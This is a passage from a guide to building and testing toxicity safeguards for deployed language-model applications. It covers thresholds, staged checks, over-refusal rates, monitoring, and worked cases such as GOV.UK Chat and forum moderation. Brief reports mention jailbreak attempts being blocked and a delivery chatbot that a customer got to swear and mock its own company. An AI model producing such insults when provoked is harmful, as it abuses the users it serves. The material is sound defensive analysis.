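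Hu's results show how much the best choice of model can depend on the base rate of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of harmful items and flagged 85% of harmless ones. OLMo had the lowest overall penalty for errors among the general-purpose models when 5% or less of the content was harmful, but weighting misses heavily favoured models that missed fewer harmful items.

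### Setting the threshold

The same costs determine where to set a single check's threshold. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, applies this reasoning to toxic comments. If a text has probability p of being toxic, letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking becomes the cheaper choice when p is above:

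$$t^* = \frac{C_{block}}{C_{miss} + C_{block}}$$

If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is 1/6, or about 0.17. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.09. These thresholds apply to true probabilities, which most scores are not.

If a score is calibrated, about 30% of the texts that score 0.3 are toxic. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on comments that several people had rated. When the model's output was a 97% probability of toxicity, only 49% of raters on average had called the comment toxic. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the comparison were also overconfident. A deployer can correct much of this overconfidence with labelled examples. One method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds and divides the result by a single number chosen to fit the examples. It cut Hu's measure of calibration error by a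 factor of 2.8 to 6. The method doesn't change which texts score higher than others, so it can't fix a check that ranks insults below harmless replies.

The examples also need to reflect the application's base rate. On a test set that is half toxic, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. The application has 499 acceptable answers for every toxic one, so if the texts are otherwise similar, the same score means odds of 9 to 499, a probability of 1.8%. A shop that considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful block should let that answer through and block only answers that score above about 0.98.

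A simpler approach is to try many thresholds on a labelled sample, add up the cost of the errors at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The deployer should then confirm the result on a second sample, because the best threshold for one sample may partly reflect chance. The costs are harder to estimate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error from the business a company would lose as customers left. That method leaves out the harm to the person insulted, so a deployer that uses it should set the cost of an undetected error higher.

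### Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

A system can also send an answer for review instead of blocking or releasing it. Review makes sense when it costs less than the expected cost of either automatic decision. In one of Yadav's examples, releasing a toxic answer costs 5, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and human review costs 0.5. The system should then release answers with a probability of toxicity below 10%, block those above 50%, and send the rest to a person. If review cost more than about 0.83, it would never be worthwhile.

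The reviewer can be a slower model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. A later version, which also used the main model's internal activity, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

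A two-stage system like this blocks only answers that both stages flag, so the formula for two checks that must agree applies. The first stage therefore needs a lower threshold than it would have alone. If the deployer lowers it until the first check catches 95% of toxic answers and flags 10% of acceptable ones, the second check processes about 10,170 answers a day instead of 100,000. If the errors are independent, 67 toxic answers get through and the system blocks about 200 acceptable ones. Most of the misses come from the second check, which still catches only 70% of the toxic answers it receives, so this slower check should be the more accurate one.

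A classifier's confidence is an unreliable guide to which texts need a second check when those texts are unlike its training data. Majhi and colleagues built a chain of word rules, a fast classifier and a larger neural model, and passed a prompt to the larger model only when the classifier's score fell within 0.15 of the midpoint. The classifier confidently passed 72% of harmful prompts from sources outside its training data, so the larger model never received them. A deployer can look for this problem by sending the slower check a random sample of what the faster one confidently passed.

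Their word rules also lowered performance on familiar prompts, from an F1 of 0.968 for the classifier alone to 0.909 with the rules in front of it. The rules decided 18% of the prompts before they reached the classifier, so later stages could not correct a mistaken block. A rule that matches "kill" should send the question about limescale to the next check instead of blocking it.

Confidence is also a poor guide to which cases people would dispute. In Yadav's data, the cheap model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much human raters disagreed, and it was often most confident about sarcastic comments that divided them. Disputed comments were much easier to identify by asking the model separate questions about categories such as insults, threats and obscenity, and checking how many of its answers were borderline. This advantage disappeared on hate speech from another platform. If the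 shop wants people to decide sarcastic cases, it should test its method for finding them on its own conversations.

Reviewers save more time when they know why a case is doubtful. Bachar and colleagues let the model report either that the evidence was unclear or that the written policy didn't cover the case. A senior reviewer can settle cases where the evidence is unclear, but gaps in the policy should go to its owner, since the same question will recur until someone changes the rule.

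### One decision for each stage

With several checks in place, it can be unclear which one should have stopped a bad answer. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, address this by giving each stage its own decision:

| Stage | Decision | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter the system? | Stop a threat against a driver and alert security |
| Routing | How should the system handle it? | Treat a report of a driver's insult as a complaint, not a returns question |
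| Evidence | Is there enough information to support an answer? | Find the relevant part of the returns policy |
| Release | May this answer go to the user? | Hold back a reply that mocks the customer |

The system logs every decision, including decisions to let something through, along with the rule and the information behind it. If the assistant insults a customer, the shop can see whether the release check passed the reply or never ran.

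The researchers removed stages to measure what each contributed. They used 400 harmful requests and counted how many produced an unsafe response:

| Configuration | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| All stages | 1 |
| Without the output check | 1 |
| Without the input check | 27 |
| Without either | 66 |

The output check served as a backup, although removing it alone made no difference on this test. Without the input check, it reduced unsafe responses from 66 to 27. The test also consisted of harmful requests, which an input check can recognise. When a polite customer gets a rude reply, only the output check of the two can help, because there is nothing wrong with the input.

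Zhou and colleagues also kept the input check but stopped the system from acting on its rejections. The system then intercepted 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although the log still recorded every rejection. Ordinary software could plausibly have the same fault, and a deployer that reads only the log would miss it. The shop should therefore confirm that blocked replies never reach the customer's screen.

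In another test, the system blocked 88% of harmful prompts, compared with 69% for the model alone, but it also refused 10.5% of harmless ones, compared with 1.5%. At 10.5%, an application with 99,800 acceptable requests a day would refuse about 10,500 of them. The experiments used one small model and single messages, so they are better evidence for separating the decisions than for using these particular checks.

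### Testing the whole system

The main test should use realistic conversations with the complete application. Staff can play customers who repeat a question, lose their temper, switch languages or quote an insult, and two people can label the assistant's replies using the toxicity policy. Testing single messages is also useful because they are quick to write and can cover many more cases.

Half the effort should go into acceptable messages that resemble toxic ones. In Hu's test, two models flagged a harmless sentence about how hard it had been for someone to come out to their parents. Another model failed to flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The shop needs examples of both kinds. The acceptable messages should include customers reporting abuse and customers swearing about a broken kettle without insulting anyone.

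Results need a breakdown by language and by the group a message mentions. Suppose 90% of an application's answers are in English, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 10% are in Polish, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The overall rate is 1.9%, which sounds tolerable, but the application withholds one in ten acceptable Polish answers. Hu's benchmark is entirely in English and has no breakdown by group or dialect, so a deployer can't get these figures from it.

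The deployer should then repeat the test with each layer removed in turn, and with pairs of layers removed where one may be backing up the other, comparing both misses and wrongful blocks. A layer that catches nothing extra and blocks hundreds of acceptable answers should be removed, unless it protects against something the test doesn't cover.

Layers need to be tested together as well as separately, because adding up their separate results can understate how often the whole system refuses harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which affected every later step.

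Testers should also check the scoring. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave an automatic judge the same prompts twice, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. That error rate would be too high for a test meant to detect one toxic answer in a thousand.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean run of 3,000 trials therefore supports an upper bound of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

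A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 toxic answers a day in the application above. The first check alone lets through only 40 in 100,000, so a system without the second check would have about a 30% chance of completing the run without a failure. The deployer would need about 25,000 trials without a failure to support a bound of 12 in 100,000.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. If the shop writes 30 messages and has a model reword each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 10%.

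A random sample of 3,000 answers would include only about six toxic ones before any check, too few to measure the detection rate precisely, so the deployer should collect toxic examples separately. With 200 of them, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 3,000 acceptable examples, a measured false-positive rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.4 points. If the deployer wants equally precise figures for each language, each needs its own sample.

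### Monitoring after release

Users will write things that no tester thought of, which is another reason to keep reading a random sample of unflagged answers. The sample gives the fairest estimate of how many toxic answers get through, but it finds very few of them. If 12 toxic answers get through each day and reviewers read 200 answers a day, they will find one about every 40 days. Reviewers should therefore also read answers that scored just below the threshold and conversations that ended in a complaint. These extra cases must stay out of the estimate because they are more likely to be toxic than a typical answer.

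Appeals reveal wrongful blocks. When the system blocks a user's message or the model's answer, the user should have an easy way to appeal, and the reviewer should judge the text before seeing the check's score. The shop can then count how many blocks reviewers overturn, by rule and by language. Appeals will miss some wrongful blocks because many customers will leave instead of appealing, so reviewers should also read a random sample of blocked text.

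The deployer should pin the version of every model and classifier so that a supplier's update can't change the system without warning, as Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective did. It should also record the system prompt, policy and thresholds used for each answer. Where a supplier doesn't offer fixed versions, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend running the same tests on a schedule and comparing each stage's results with its earlier ones. A sudden change in one stage's results can reveal an update the supplier didn't disclose.

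The system needs another test after every change, even one that seems cosmetic. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions to four models, on three benchmarks each. In four of the 12 combinations, the model's errors went from mostly one kind to mostly the other. The shop can first run a new version in the background on live conversations, without acting on its verdicts, and have people read the conversations where the old and new verdicts differ. It should add new examples to the test set from time to time, since developers may gradually tune the system to the old ones.

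The deployer also needs a rule for when to switch the assistant off, written before there is pressure to keep it running. One threat or racial slur from the assistant might be enough. For ordinary insults, the rule can be a daily limit on confirmed complaints. If reviewers normally confirm three a day and the complaints are independent, ten or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 900 days. The shop could stop the assistant at ten and show customers the returns page and a phone number instead. It should also stop the assistant if the output check doesn't respond, because replies would otherwise go out unchecked. A named person on each shift needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and it should stay off until it has passed the full test again.

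## Worked choices for five applications

The same procedure can lead to very different safeguards. A government chatbot can decline anything outside its guidance, but a novelist's writing tool has to produce insults and a moderation assistant has to read them. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the British government's chatbot, has published some results and its reasons for choosing its guardrails, so its choice is the easiest of the five to examine.

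### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about public services in the government's mobile app. In the weeks before the official launch in May 2026, demand was strongest for answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The chatbot isn't meant to give advice, so it might explain who can claim help with childcare but shouldn't tell a parent whether to go back to work. Users have to sign in and opt in. The government promised in its press release, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026), that helplines will remain available. Someone whose question is wrongly blocked can therefore get help elsewhere, which makes a strict check more acceptable than in a crisis service.

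The most important safeguard is probably the restriction to official content. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, describes how this works in its October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. GDS starts with more than 700,000 pages and removes the types of document likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. It splits these into roughly 700,000 passages, and a search finds the ones closest in meaning to the user's question. The language model then writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages, under instructions to ignore what it learned in training.

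Official guidance contains few insults for a model to repeat, so the restriction should reduce toxicity as well as factual errors. But the model still words every answer itself and could add a rebuke that isn't in the guidance, such as telling the user they should have read the page more carefully, so the answers still need to be checked.

GDS chose that check in July 2024 and explained the choice in a decision record, GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024). People who were deliberately trying to provoke bad answers had succeeded in ways that the team didn't think better instructions to the model would fix. The team considered three kinds of output check:

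- Several separate checks, each a call to a language model with its own rule. This would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive, and it would use up more of the supplier's limit on requests.
- One combined check, with all the rules in a single prompt. This would be faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and the complicated prompt might cause mistakes.
- A fine-tuned model, trained on many synthetic examples. This might be more accurate, but it would need a large training set and retraining, and would cost more to run.

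GDS chose the combined check mainly to save money and time. If an answer were 300 tokens long and GDS had six rules of 200 tokens each, six separate checks would process 3,000 tokens because each would reread the answer, while a combined check would process 1,500. Running the six checks at once would avoid most of the extra delay but would still use six requests. GDS also had a deadline for its first public pilot. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the check and reported "good results for accuracy", but gave no figures in the record.

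The record is weaker evidence against the fine-tuned model. The GDS team stopped after some preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that it would have no evidence-based comparison. It also postponed studying whether the order of the rules mattered. That was a risk, since OpenAI later reported that adding policies to one prompt made its guard model slightly less accurate. With more time, GDS might have chosen differently.

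GDS separately decided against fine-tuning the model that writes the answers. *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's summary of early experiments, explains that guidance changes often, so looking up the current pages produces more accurate answers.

By April 2026, the chatbot had checks on both questions and answers. The main ones come from GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, DSIT's record and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

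| Stage | What the check does |
|---|---|
| Question | Pattern rules reject messages containing a phone number, email address or card number, and tell the user why |
| Question | A language model decides whether the message is a jailbreak attempt |
| Question | A router separates greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and picks a way to respond to each |
| Answer | One language-model call checks the answer against a numbered list of rules, covering matters such as personal information, illegal activity and political rhetoric |

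According to DSIT's record, the answer check also covers language and tone, so it should catch a rude reply. The check returns the numbers of any rules the answer broke, so the team can count how often each rule triggers. This recovers some of the transparency that GDS gave up by combining the rules.

One weakness is that the version GDS tested in autumn 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both to write the answers and to check them. Models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so if Sonnet 4 writes a condescending sentence, it may also fail to flag it when checking. GDS could measure this overlap by having people label a sample of answers, then comparing Sonnet 4's judgements and a different model's with those labels.

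#### What the pilots showed

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. There were 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS says the guardrails stopped all of them. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope, and the average wait was 10.7 seconds.

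No successes in 508 attempts is a good result. If the attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because people often copy jailbreaks from each other, so the 508 messages may contain far fewer different tricks. GDS also counted only the attempts it recognised. A jailbreak that passed for an ordinary question and worked could be missing from both the attempts and the successes.

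GDS built the guardrails, counted the attempts and judged the outcomes. The AI Security Institute helped, but it belongs to the same department, as GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) notes. Lloyd's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned "independent evaluation" without naming an evaluator. DSIT's record is more cautious than the headline result. In it, the department reports that the institute and a separate security test both found the chatbot resilient overall, but warns that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

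Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests, because GDS keeps the guardrail prompts private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the prompts would give attackers a significant advantage and that they contain inflammatory examples that could embarrass the government. Both reasons are sensible, but GDS could still give the prompts to an evaluator outside government and publish the error rates the evaluator finds.

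The 508 attempts also provide little evidence of how the chatbot treats polite users, who asked about 98% of the questions. For them, the more likely mistake is a wrongly withheld answer. The 2024 decision record called for particular attention to false positives, and accepted that some inappropriate answers would be missed while the pilot was closed to the general public. But GDS's account of the pilots gives no false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the chatbot would have wrongly withheld 260 answers to the 26,000 ordinary questions. False positives may explain some of the 12% of in-scope questions that got no answer, though the chatbot also failed to answer questions that it treated as ambiguous.

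The safeguards also slow the answers down. Users liked a version that displayed the beginning of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but GDS would have to redesign some guardrails to offer it. Keeping the wait seems right for now, since people asking about tax can usually spare ten seconds, and showing them a sentence from the government and then withdrawing it might do lasting damage to trust.

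The staged release was also a good choice. From March 26, 2026, GDS offered the chatbot to app users without advertising it, and watched how the safeguards worked while more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still called the chatbot experimental and described an introduction that tells new users what it is for. If the combined check is too strict, people will rephrase harmless questions after a block, and one numbered rule will probably account for most of the withheld answers. GDS could then move that rule into a separate check without replacing the others.

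### A homework tutor for children

GOV.UK Chat's restriction to approved content would also suit a homework tutor. But children need more protection from belittling replies, and they may tell the tutor things that an adult has to act on.

An invented tutor for pupils aged 8 to 11 is used in 300 schools. It helps with mathematics, reading and history in English, draws on teacher-approved lessons, and writes 40,000 replies a day. Its policy treats "You should know this by now" as toxic, although an adult learner might not mind. The policy lets the tutor explain in a history lesson that a word is a racial insult, but not use the word in an example sentence. When a pupil writes "I'm so stupid", the tutor should encourage her and continue with the sum.

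The tutor holds back each reply until a strict output check finishes. If the check flags the reply, the pupil sees a hint that a teacher wrote in advance for that exercise. Suppose 40 of about 40,000 replies a day are belittling, and the check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would replace 36 belittling replies and about 1,600 good ones, and four belittling replies would reach pupils. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if each produced an error message. Here the low threshold is worth keeping, because a pupil whose reply is wrongly flagged still gets a hint, though the reply would have explained more.

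The input check looks for signs that a child is in danger, as in "My stepdad hits me when I get sums wrong". Most published harm categories describe the text and not the child's situation, so the company has to write this rule itself. The check sends an alert to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of 40,000 daily messages, it would send 200 false alerts a day, or about two per school every three days. A safeguarding lead could handle that during school hours. An alert sent at nine in the evening may go unread, so the tutor should also display a children's helpline number immediately.

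A word filter on pupils' messages would be a mistake. It would block "I'm so stupid", and a child who had just described being hit might get a warning about language. The company also shouldn't require a person to approve every reply, because a child stuck on a fraction won't wait. Parents shouldn't be able to loosen the settings, because the tutor can't tell which child is typing on a shared tablet.

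The most likely error is giving pupils a general hint when they need a specific explanation. If they often repeat the question after seeing the hint, the check is too strict. If most repeats come from history lessons, the policy needs a clearer exception for that subject.

### A fiction-writing tool for adults

A threshold strict enough for the tutor would make a novelist's tool nearly useless. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 passages a day for adult subscribers, 3,000 of which contain cruel or hateful dialogue that the writers wanted. Five others contain abuse directed at a real person. If a general toxicity classifier flagged 80% of the cruel dialogue and all five abusive passages, it would raise 2,400 false alarms to catch five violations. Requiring a higher score to flag a passage wouldn't help much, because a villain's speech may score higher than a real threat.

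The policy therefore allows characters to insult each other but doesn't allow abuse of the writer or any real private person. It never allows sexual content involving minors.

The tool can enforce the difference by keeping the story separate from its comments to the writer. GDS has its model return answers in a structured format, mainly for consistency and accuracy. A fiction tool could use the same technique to put the passage in one field and the comment in another. An ordinary classifier with a low threshold would check only the comments, such as "This chapter is as dull as your last one". A guard model, given the policy, the writer's request and the surrounding scene, would check the passage for the few things the tool must never write.

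When choosing a model, the company should test whether it can write a convincing bigot without refusing or giving the character a sudden change of heart, whereas a shop would want the model least likely to write an insult. The company should not use routine human review, because subscribers won't want strangers reading their unpublished manuscripts. Staff can read a passage when a writer appeals against a block or someone complains about published text.

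The hardest error to prevent is harassment disguised as fiction. The guard model can't distinguish a character called "Dave from number 12" from the writer's real neighbour. When a request combines a threat with identifying details, the tool can prompt the writer to say whether the person is real, but some people will lie. A complaint from a real person targeted this way would show that the check had missed a case, and several such complaints would justify stricter rules about addresses and workplaces. The check is too strict if writers start leaving gaps in the dialogue and filling in the insults themselves.

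### A moderation assistant for a forum

A moderation assistant has to read abuse but doesn't need to write any. Forum operators used Perspective API for much of this work, and because of its closure they are moving towards language models that follow each community's own rules. The change at Discourse, which makes widely used forum software, is a good example because the company had offered both kinds of tool.

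One tool was a plugin that sent posts to Perspective. Discourse suggested asking authors to reconsider posts that scored above about 0.85, and flagging posts above 0.9 for moderators. The standard setting would flag a friendly "love you man" with a swear word in the middle. The other was a module that used Detoxify. It worked well for company-run forums with no tolerance for typical toxicity, but Discourse found that it flagged too many posts in more lenient communities.

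Discourse has since removed the Detoxify module. It said that communities were limited to one model they couldn't adapt to their needs, that the thresholds were confusing, and that the module performed poorly. Because Perspective is due to close, the company has also been contacting customers who still use the Perspective plugin. Discourse has a commercial interest in the switch because its hosting plans include the replacement models. Its announcement gives no error rates, so the case that the new models are more flexible is stronger than the case that they are more accurate.

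In the newer system, an administrator writes the rules in a prompt and a language model labels each new post. The software searches the model's response for a set word and acts if the word appears. The setup guide, Discourse's *Toxiciteitsdetectie instellen in uw community*, recommends the labels "toxic" and "positive" and warns against labels with similar wording. A search for "toxic" would presumably also match "not toxic". The sample prompt tells the model to choose "positive" when it is unsure, which risks missing some abuse in order to avoid false alarms.

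The sample is a useful start but needs editing. Its ten criteria for toxicity include threats, insults, spam, false information and a condescending tone, although the same guide advises that narrower prompts work better. It also has no rule about quotations, so a member who reports that someone called her a slur might be flagged along with the person who wrote it.

Suppose a motorcycle repair forum gets 5,000 posts a day, 50 of which break its rules. Its members swear constantly and mock each other's bikes. The forum's policy could allow both, forbid insults to a person's intelligence or background, and let members quote abuse to report or challenge it. The assistant should receive the earlier posts in the thread and return only a label and a short reason.

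If the assistant catches 85% of the violations and wrongly flags 3% of the other posts, moderators will get about 190 flags a day, about 150 of them false alarms. Reading all the flagged posts will take roughly an hour and a half at thirty seconds each. Discourse can also delete flagged posts automatically or silence their authors, but this forum should reject both options because about 150 acceptable posts a day would be deleted or get their authors silenced. Flagged posts can stay visible until a moderator decides, except for apparent threats, which the software should hide at once.

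Another design runs a fixed check before applying the community's rules. Gainsight, which sells software for customer communities, sends every post through OpenAI's moderation tool, then checks the posts that pass against the community's guidelines. This is reasonable for a company's product forum, but on the motorcycle forum the fixed check could block a joke before the assistant applies the rule that allows it.

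Discourse's trial on its own support forum showed that it can be hard to tell whether a moderation assistant is working. A language model sent suggestions to a chat channel, and human moderators made every decision. With the first prompt, the model flagged nothing, which was plausible on a friendly forum, but the developer couldn't be sure the system was running until the team added a counter. He then told the model to be suspicious of every post, which made the channel noisy and showed that the assistant could raise flags, but not that the flags were useful.

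The team also couldn't run a new prompt on old posts at the time. It had to wait for new problems to appear, and the developer warned that refining a prompt this way could take months. The motorcycle forum can avoid much of this delay by saving a few hundred posts that its moderators have already ruled on, including friendly swearing and quoted abuse, and testing every new prompt on them. In daily use, the warning signs are that moderators dismiss nearly every flag, or that no flags arrive while members are still reporting abuse.

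Privacy can also affect the choice of model. During the trial, Discourse approved the cheaper model, Google's Gemini Flash, only for public posts and changed the software so that nothing else was scanned. Communiteq's *Using an EU-based LLM for AI-Powered Content Moderation in Discourse* recommends a model from the French company Mistral so that posts are not sent abroad. The motorcycle forum can leave private messages out of automatic moderation and rely on a button for reporting them.

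### An internal document summariser

A summariser may have to repeat the abuse it reads. For example, staff at a housing association, a landlord that provides low-cost homes, might use a model to summarise 2,000 tenant complaints a month. One email includes the sentence "If he parks there again I'll smash his windows". A summary that says the tenant "expressed frustration about parking" would be polite but dangerously wrong, because it omits the threat.

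As with a clinic's notes, the policy requires exact quotations with a named speaker and bars the model from adding insults or judgements of its own. The model can write "a difficult tenant" only when quoting someone who used those words.

Three automatic checks follow from this policy. A simple program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in the source. This catches invented quotes and takes little compute. A classifier with a low threshold checks the rest of the summary for rude language. The same classifier scores the source and flags the summary if the source contains a threat and the summary doesn't. The summary links to the source, and staff have to open it before they act on a complaint.

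The housing association should not use an input filter, because it would remove the complaints that most need attention. It should also not use an ordinary output filter, which could flag summaries for accurately repeating abuse, as Perspective may have done in Gugg and colleagues' test. Having a second employee approve every summary would take about 67 hours a month at two minutes each and save little, because the first employee has to read the source anyway.

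An internal tool can still affect people outside the organisation. In October 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical investigation of two AI tools that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses in asylum cases.

One of them summarises claimants' cases. Open Rights Group found that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that spot checks showed a higher error rate than the pilot had. These findings concern accuracy in general, not toxicity, and come from an organisation that campaigns on such issues. They matter here because an asylum claim can depend on the exact words of a threat, and a summary that softened them could make the danger seem less serious.

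The number of summaries people check matters more than the percentage. If the housing association checked 0.3% of its summaries, it would check six a month. Even if all six were faultless, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. Checking 150 random summaries without finding an error would lower that upper limit to about 2%.

The most likely serious error is a summary that omits or softens a threat, especially a veiled one such as "I know which school his kids go to", which the classifier may not recognise in the original. The choice of layers is wrong if staff keep finding threats that the summaries left out. It is also wrong if the records show that staff have stopped opening the originals, because the association would then be relying on a human check that no longer happens.

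### The five choices compared

| Application | Main safeguards | Rejected | Expected error | Sign of a wrong choice | Scope feature that changed the choice most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Official content only; one combined check on each answer | A separate check for each rule; a fine-tuned guard model | Acceptable answers withheld | Users rephrase harmless questions after a block | Permitted answers: only what published guidance supports |
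| Homework tutor (invented) | Strict output check with a prewritten hint; alerts to the school | Word filter on pupils' messages | A general hint replaces a good explanation | Pupils repeat the question after the hint | Users: young children |
| Fiction-writing tool (invented) | Separate checks for the story and for comments to the writer | General toxicity classifier on the story | Harassment disguised as fiction | Real people complain, or writers fill in the insults themselves | Purpose: writing characters who may be hateful |
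| Forum moderation assistant (documented software, invented forum) | Language model with the community's rules; human review of flags | Fixed classifier; automatic deletion | False alarms in the review queue | Moderators dismiss nearly every flag, or get none while members report abuse | Community: what its members accept from each other |
| Document summariser (invented) | Exact check of quotations; comparison with the source; staff read the original | Input filter; ordinary output filter | A threat is missing or softened | Staff find omitted threats, or stop opening the originals | Task: preserving abuse that the source contains |

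## Dividing responsibility between model creators and deployers

Most companies that deploy an application like these five use a model that another company trained. When the application insults someone, each company can plausibly blame the other. If the shop's assistant mocks a customer, the model's creator can argue that the shop should have checked the reply, and the shop can argue that the creator sold it a model that produces insults.

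The most workable rule is to give each task to the company that can do it well at the lower cost, and to make the deployer answer to the user first, whoever caused the fault. This rule draws on the principles of control, knowledge, cost and profit. People often propose these separately, but each leads to bad decisions when used alone.

### Control, knowledge, cost and profit

The simplest principle is that whoever controls a part of the system is responsible for it. The creator controls the training data and safety training, while the deployer controls the system prompt, the toxicity policy and usually the guardrails. If a shop deploys a chatbot, it would be pointless to blame the shop for web pages in the training data that it never saw. A creator that chooses to publish a model's parameters can't correct the copies afterwards, but it should still be responsible for faults it could have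 fixed before release.

Responsibility could instead depend on what each company knows about how people use the application. In January 2025 the British bank Virgin Money apologised after its chatbot told off a customer for typing "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The creator of a general filter has some reason to be wary of that word, but the bank could have been expected to test its own name. Under this principle, however, a deployer that never read its complaints would bear less responsibility because it knew less. The principle works better if it covers whatever a company could reasonably have found out. It then applies to creators too, since they may know from their own tests that a model handles Tamil badly.

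The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 2,000 companies use a model that fails to recognise Tamil slurs. If each spends $3,000 finding the fault and working around it, they spend $6 million in total, while the creator might fix it once for $200,000. For ordinary rudeness, the deployer can be the one who avoids the problem more cheaply. A shop can add a rule against comments on customers' intelligence in an hour, but the creator would have to learn the customs of 2,000 businesses to write such rules for them all.

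The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised a similar idea when it asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* whether some companies should bear more responsibility because they are better able to identify and reduce risks. However, the costs of reducing risks are mostly unknown in advance. Assigning a task only to the company that can do it at the lowest cost also removes the other company's reason to keep a backup, which matters because no single safeguard catches everything.

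Profit is a poor basis for deciding who should mitigate toxicity. The British government makes no profit from GOV.UK Chat, but it is the only organisation that can edit the chatbot's rules. A model's creator may earn a fraction of a cent from a reply that insults a customer, or nothing if it gave the model away. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay compensation, because a company that profits from an application should also cover the losses it causes users.

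### How much the creator can settle in advance

Kensho holds the creator responsible for safety, including deciding how to clean the training data if nobody has already done so. The best argument for this view is that a fix to the model reaches every application built on it, including those whose owners never thought about toxicity. Most deployers also can't retrain a closed model.

A model's creator doesn't know how each deployer will use the model. A homework tutor and a novelist's writing tool need very different limits, and a creator that tried to prevent every possible offence would make the model refuse reasonable requests in every application.

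Some replies are wrong in almost every application. Hardly any company wants its assistant to praise Hitler or mock a customer who asks for help, and it is wasteful to make thousands of deployers each prevent this. A small shop may also not know which failures to look for. These are reasons against leaving toxicity mitigation to deployers, which some people favor because only deployers know what counts as toxic in their applications.

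The creator should supply a model that is civil by default, recognises abuse, and lets deployers change its behaviour within limits. The deployer should decide everything that depends on the setting, such as whether fictional characters may swear or summaries may quote threats. A deployer that changes the default should test the result.

### DPD: an update that nobody caught

In January 2024 a customer got a chatbot run by the delivery company DPD to swear. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) identifies him as Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician who was trying to trace a missing parcel and began testing the chatbot's limits. Its reply contained an obscenity and a promise to be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing" (Fortune, 2024). It also wrote a haiku criticising DPD.

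DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* (Silicon UK) and *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) both reported that DPD disabled part of the service.

By DPD's account, the failure was mainly in the deployer's layers. The company released an update without catching the change in behaviour, and no output check stopped the swearing. Even a crude word filter would have caught it, with almost no downside. Swearing on request isn't clearly a fault in the model, since the novelist's tool would need to do it. The incident is also a borderline case of toxicity, because the customer invited the language and the chatbot mostly insulted DPD.

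DPD's statement didn't explain what the update had changed. If a supplier had replaced the model without notice, the supplier would share the blame. DPD would still have needed to test the new version or, if it had no warning, to run a check that didn't depend on the model. DPD was right to switch off the AI quickly, and only DPD could make that decision.

### Grok: instructions, missing checks and perhaps the model

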